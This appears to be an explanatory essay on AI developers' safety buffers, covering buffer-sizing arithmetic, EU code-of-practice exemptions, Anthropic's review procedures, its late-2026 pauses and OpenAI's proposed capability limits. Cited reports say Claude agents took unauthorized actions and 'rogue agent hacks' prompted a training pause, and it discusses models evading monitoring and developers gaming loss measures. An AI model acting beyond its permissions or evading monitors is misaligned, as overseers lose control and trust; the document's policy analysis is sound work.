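By the reviewer's figures, a threefold buffer would leave an 18% chance that a model just under the trigger passes the feared level before the next test, and the developer accepts only 5%. A fourfold buffer would lower the chance to about 4%. The threefold proposal therefore fails, and fourfold is the smallest buffer the evidence supports.

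The formula also leaves out how long the next set of safeguards takes to build. At ninefold growth a year, a sixfold buffer gives the developer at most ten months between the trigger and the feared level, and a threefold buffer gives six. If the safeguards take eight months to build, a threefold buffer is too small, however accurate the developer's tests are. A fourfold buffer is also too small, because it gives about seven and a half months.

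The board approves a cut to fivefold, which gives almost nine months. It will consider fourfold after the next full round of tests, if engineers can have the safeguards ready sooner. A fivefold buffer would also remain large enough until the average missed gain, now 1.20, reached 1.5. A fourfold buffer would become too small at 1.25, so ordinary noise in the results could keep switching the buffer back and forth.

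The developer now publishes three measurements every month: growth between tests, the gain the second team finds, and the time staff take to notice a filter switched off on purpose. The sixfold buffer returns within a week if growth between tests exceeds 1.5, the average missed gain exceeds 1.5, or a filter stays off for more than a month. The head of security can restore the buffer without a meeting, but only the board can cut it again.

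### What existing AI rules require

The EU's code of practice already allows a reduction of one kind. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer can assess a model more lightly if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must usually have completed a full risk assessment, and the developer must know it well. The new model must then meet three conditions:

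- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities. The developer may ignore small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

If the model qualifies, the developer can skip independent external evaluation and need not give outside evaluators free access after release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the Code, also drops the six-monthly reassessment for such models. These exemptions save effort when a company releases a smaller or cheaper version of a model it has already studied.

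The clause is much safer than a comparison with the previous generation, because a clearly stronger model can't qualify. A model that qualified by comparison has normally skipped part of the full assessment, so it seems unable to serve as the next reference. This helps prevent a chain of small increases in which each model looks similar to the one before. But quick tests can miss a difference if both models score near the top. Under the Code, developers should allow a wide enough margin for such errors, but it doesn't specify how wide.

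A reference model can also lose its status, for example if someone finds a danger that the original assessment missed. A developer that relied on it then has six months to find another reference or complete the steps it skipped. People can keep using the developer's model during that time, even though the case for lighter checks no longer holds. By comparison, the FAA gives an airline 30 days to investigate and report.

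The European Commission's Code covers conditions for reversal better. Before releasing a model, a developer must report which foreseeable conditions would undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. If the risk stops being acceptable, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the model again. When it changes its safety framework, it must also record how and why, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming the update.

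#### Who reviews Anthropic's decisions

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They then send the report and staff criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The report needs their approval only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

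An outside reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment. The comments can therefore arrive five weeks after the executives have decided. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the Trust look at a report, and may later require this. This order matters for a buffer reduction because a reviewer who finds the forecasting error in the example above should be able to stop the cut.

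Neither a reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people can't have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams that depend entirely on business from companies like itself. Anthropic proposes the reviewers, and the Trust must approve them.

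Anthropic may remove material from the public report for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, and the policy allows for other reasons. It must acknowledge each redaction and try to justify it briefly. Outside reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and they comment on whether the public redactions are reasonable. At least 200 employees also receive the full report, whereas until July 2026 all staff with regular clearance received it.

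Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the Trust asks for one, though the review may be private. Even if the Trust doesn't ask, Anthropic must arrange one when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. Anthropic declared in November that the threshold had been met, which makes a compulsory review of its next report more likely. But this second requirement applies only if a model in the report has crossed the threshold, and the declaration was partly about future models.

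The larger gap is that these reviews cover risk reports, but a smaller buffer would normally be a change to the policy itself. The board can approve such changes without an outside review, and Anthropic can publish them on the day they take effect. A company could close the gap by sending the proposed wording to the same reviewers 30 days before the change takes effect.

### Who has to prove the case

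Every step in this procedure puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the smaller buffer. People who favour relaxing the rules can reasonably object that caution also harms people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a buffer delays a model that would speed up medical research, some patients who might have lived will die, and no later change in the policy can help them.

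A rule can also lose credibility if it keeps triggering for models that turn out to be harmless. Staff may start to treat it as paperwork, look for ways around it, and act more slowly when the danger is real. Aviation regulators kept much of their authority by relaxing a limit that engine data no longer supported. A company that never relaxes its rules gives its researchers little reason to collect better evidence.

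The argument about competitors is that users will move to developers with weaker safeguards, so a careful company's buffer may reduce its influence without making anyone safer. OpenAI uses a similar argument to call for shared rules. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI development. The competitor argument supports a common standard better than it supports one company shrinking its own buffer, since a rival's weak safeguards don't make that company's model less capable.

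Those who would keep the burden on the developer point out that the developer usually runs the tests, interprets them and profits from a favourable answer. Amodei has conceded part of this. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes him as saying of Anthropic's risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An honest team can also persuade itself that its work is safe, as the designers of the Quebec Bridge did.

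A smaller buffer is also easier to approve than to reverse. Staff build timetables and products around the new rule, and returning to the old one looks like an admission of error. Anthropic hasn't restored its sixfold buffer or its three-month testing interval. Some relaxations have been reversed, however. The FAA shortened the limit for the Boeing 787, and American steel designers gave up the higher stresses allowed in wartime in 1946. In both cases a government body controlled the rule, and the people who benefited from the relaxation couldn't keep it on their own.

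Irreversible harm is the strongest reason to keep the burden where it is. The European Commission says risks that are difficult or impossible to reverse deserve particular attention. An engineered virus can keep spreading long after a developer has restored its filters. Losing medical benefits can also do irreversible harm, but the harm from a delay of a few months is limited, while the harm from a catastrophe may not be.

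Suppose keeping a buffer for another year costs society $2 billion in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. A cut is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of catastrophe in that year by less than 0.4 percentage points. By the rule of three, showing that a yearly risk is below 0.4% would take about 750 comparable years without an accident, so a developer needs direct evidence about the parts of the buffer. If the lost benefits were $50 billion, the limit would be 10 percentage points, so people who think the benefits are very large will reasonably accept more risk. They should say so instead of presenting the cut as a technical correction.

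Defenders of a buffer should have duties too. They could publish a yearly account of the delays and blocked work it causes, and say what evidence would persuade them to reduce it. Otherwise a developer could meet every reasonable request and still get no answer.

### Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's proposed limits

In late 2026 the two companies moved towards wider safety margins. Anthropic announced or described four separate measures on 30 November, and some news reports conflated them.

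| What Anthropic delayed or limited | For how long |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | While staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of its next model, the main early stage of training | At least six weeks, with a possible extension in January |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

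The six-week delay applies to pretraining, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said that no security incident prompted that delay, and that its main purposes were to protect the model's weights from theft and improve alignment. The headline of *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) suggests that the release pause lasts six weeks, but the passage Johnson quotes from Amodei's essay ties that pause to the classifiers and gives no date.

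The pause doesn't withdraw models already on sale or stop Anthropic's research. The phrase "general release" also allows the company to give selected partners early access, as it did with the Mythos models. An outsider can't easily tell when the pause should end, because "improve" isn't tied to a stated level of performance.

Anthropic had set clearer conditions for an earlier pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two of the summer's incidents. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that it moved staff into security work and required each team to meet security criteria before returning to its normal job.

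Critics doubt that the November measures will slow AI much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a company can lose much of its lead to a delay that slows its progress only slightly. Lifland's estimate also doesn't measure the delay's main purpose, improving security and alignment.

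The waiting period may matter more. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Amodei wants a law to set it at 60 to 90 days at first, while Anthropic tries 14. Lifland's model suggests that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the longer wait would delay it by about two months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. It does at least let Anthropic practise a rule that a government might later extend.

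Lifland also disagrees with making each new model wait for evidence that it is safe. He would rather cap the computation that companies spend on AI research, partly because the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputed judgements. The same objection applies to the six steps. A developer can use them to reject an unsupported cut to the buffer, but if two competent reviewers disagree about the evidence, somebody still has to decide whether to make the cut. In that case, keeping the existing buffer is safest.

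#### A limit on how well models predict text

OpenAI's proposal is closer to a formal safety buffer for the whole industry. In November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

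OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Researchers calculate it from the model's *pretraining loss*, its average prediction error after the first stage of training:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Companies can track this single number during training, before anyone has built a product around the model.

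Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that using loss as a limit has three drawbacks. The largest is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns during reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward the model for solving problems.

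凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. It also reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although GPT-4.5 was the weaker model.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. A developer could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

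Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would make the limit harder to cheat, but the measures will sometimes give conflicting results, as they did for GPT-4.5 and o3. Companies would have to agree beforehand to stop when any one limit is crossed. Otherwise, each could choose whichever measure let it continue.

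Constantin notes that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The developers will also need to decide who may loosen a limit and on what evidence. It would be easier to agree on this now, before a limit is holding back any company's model.
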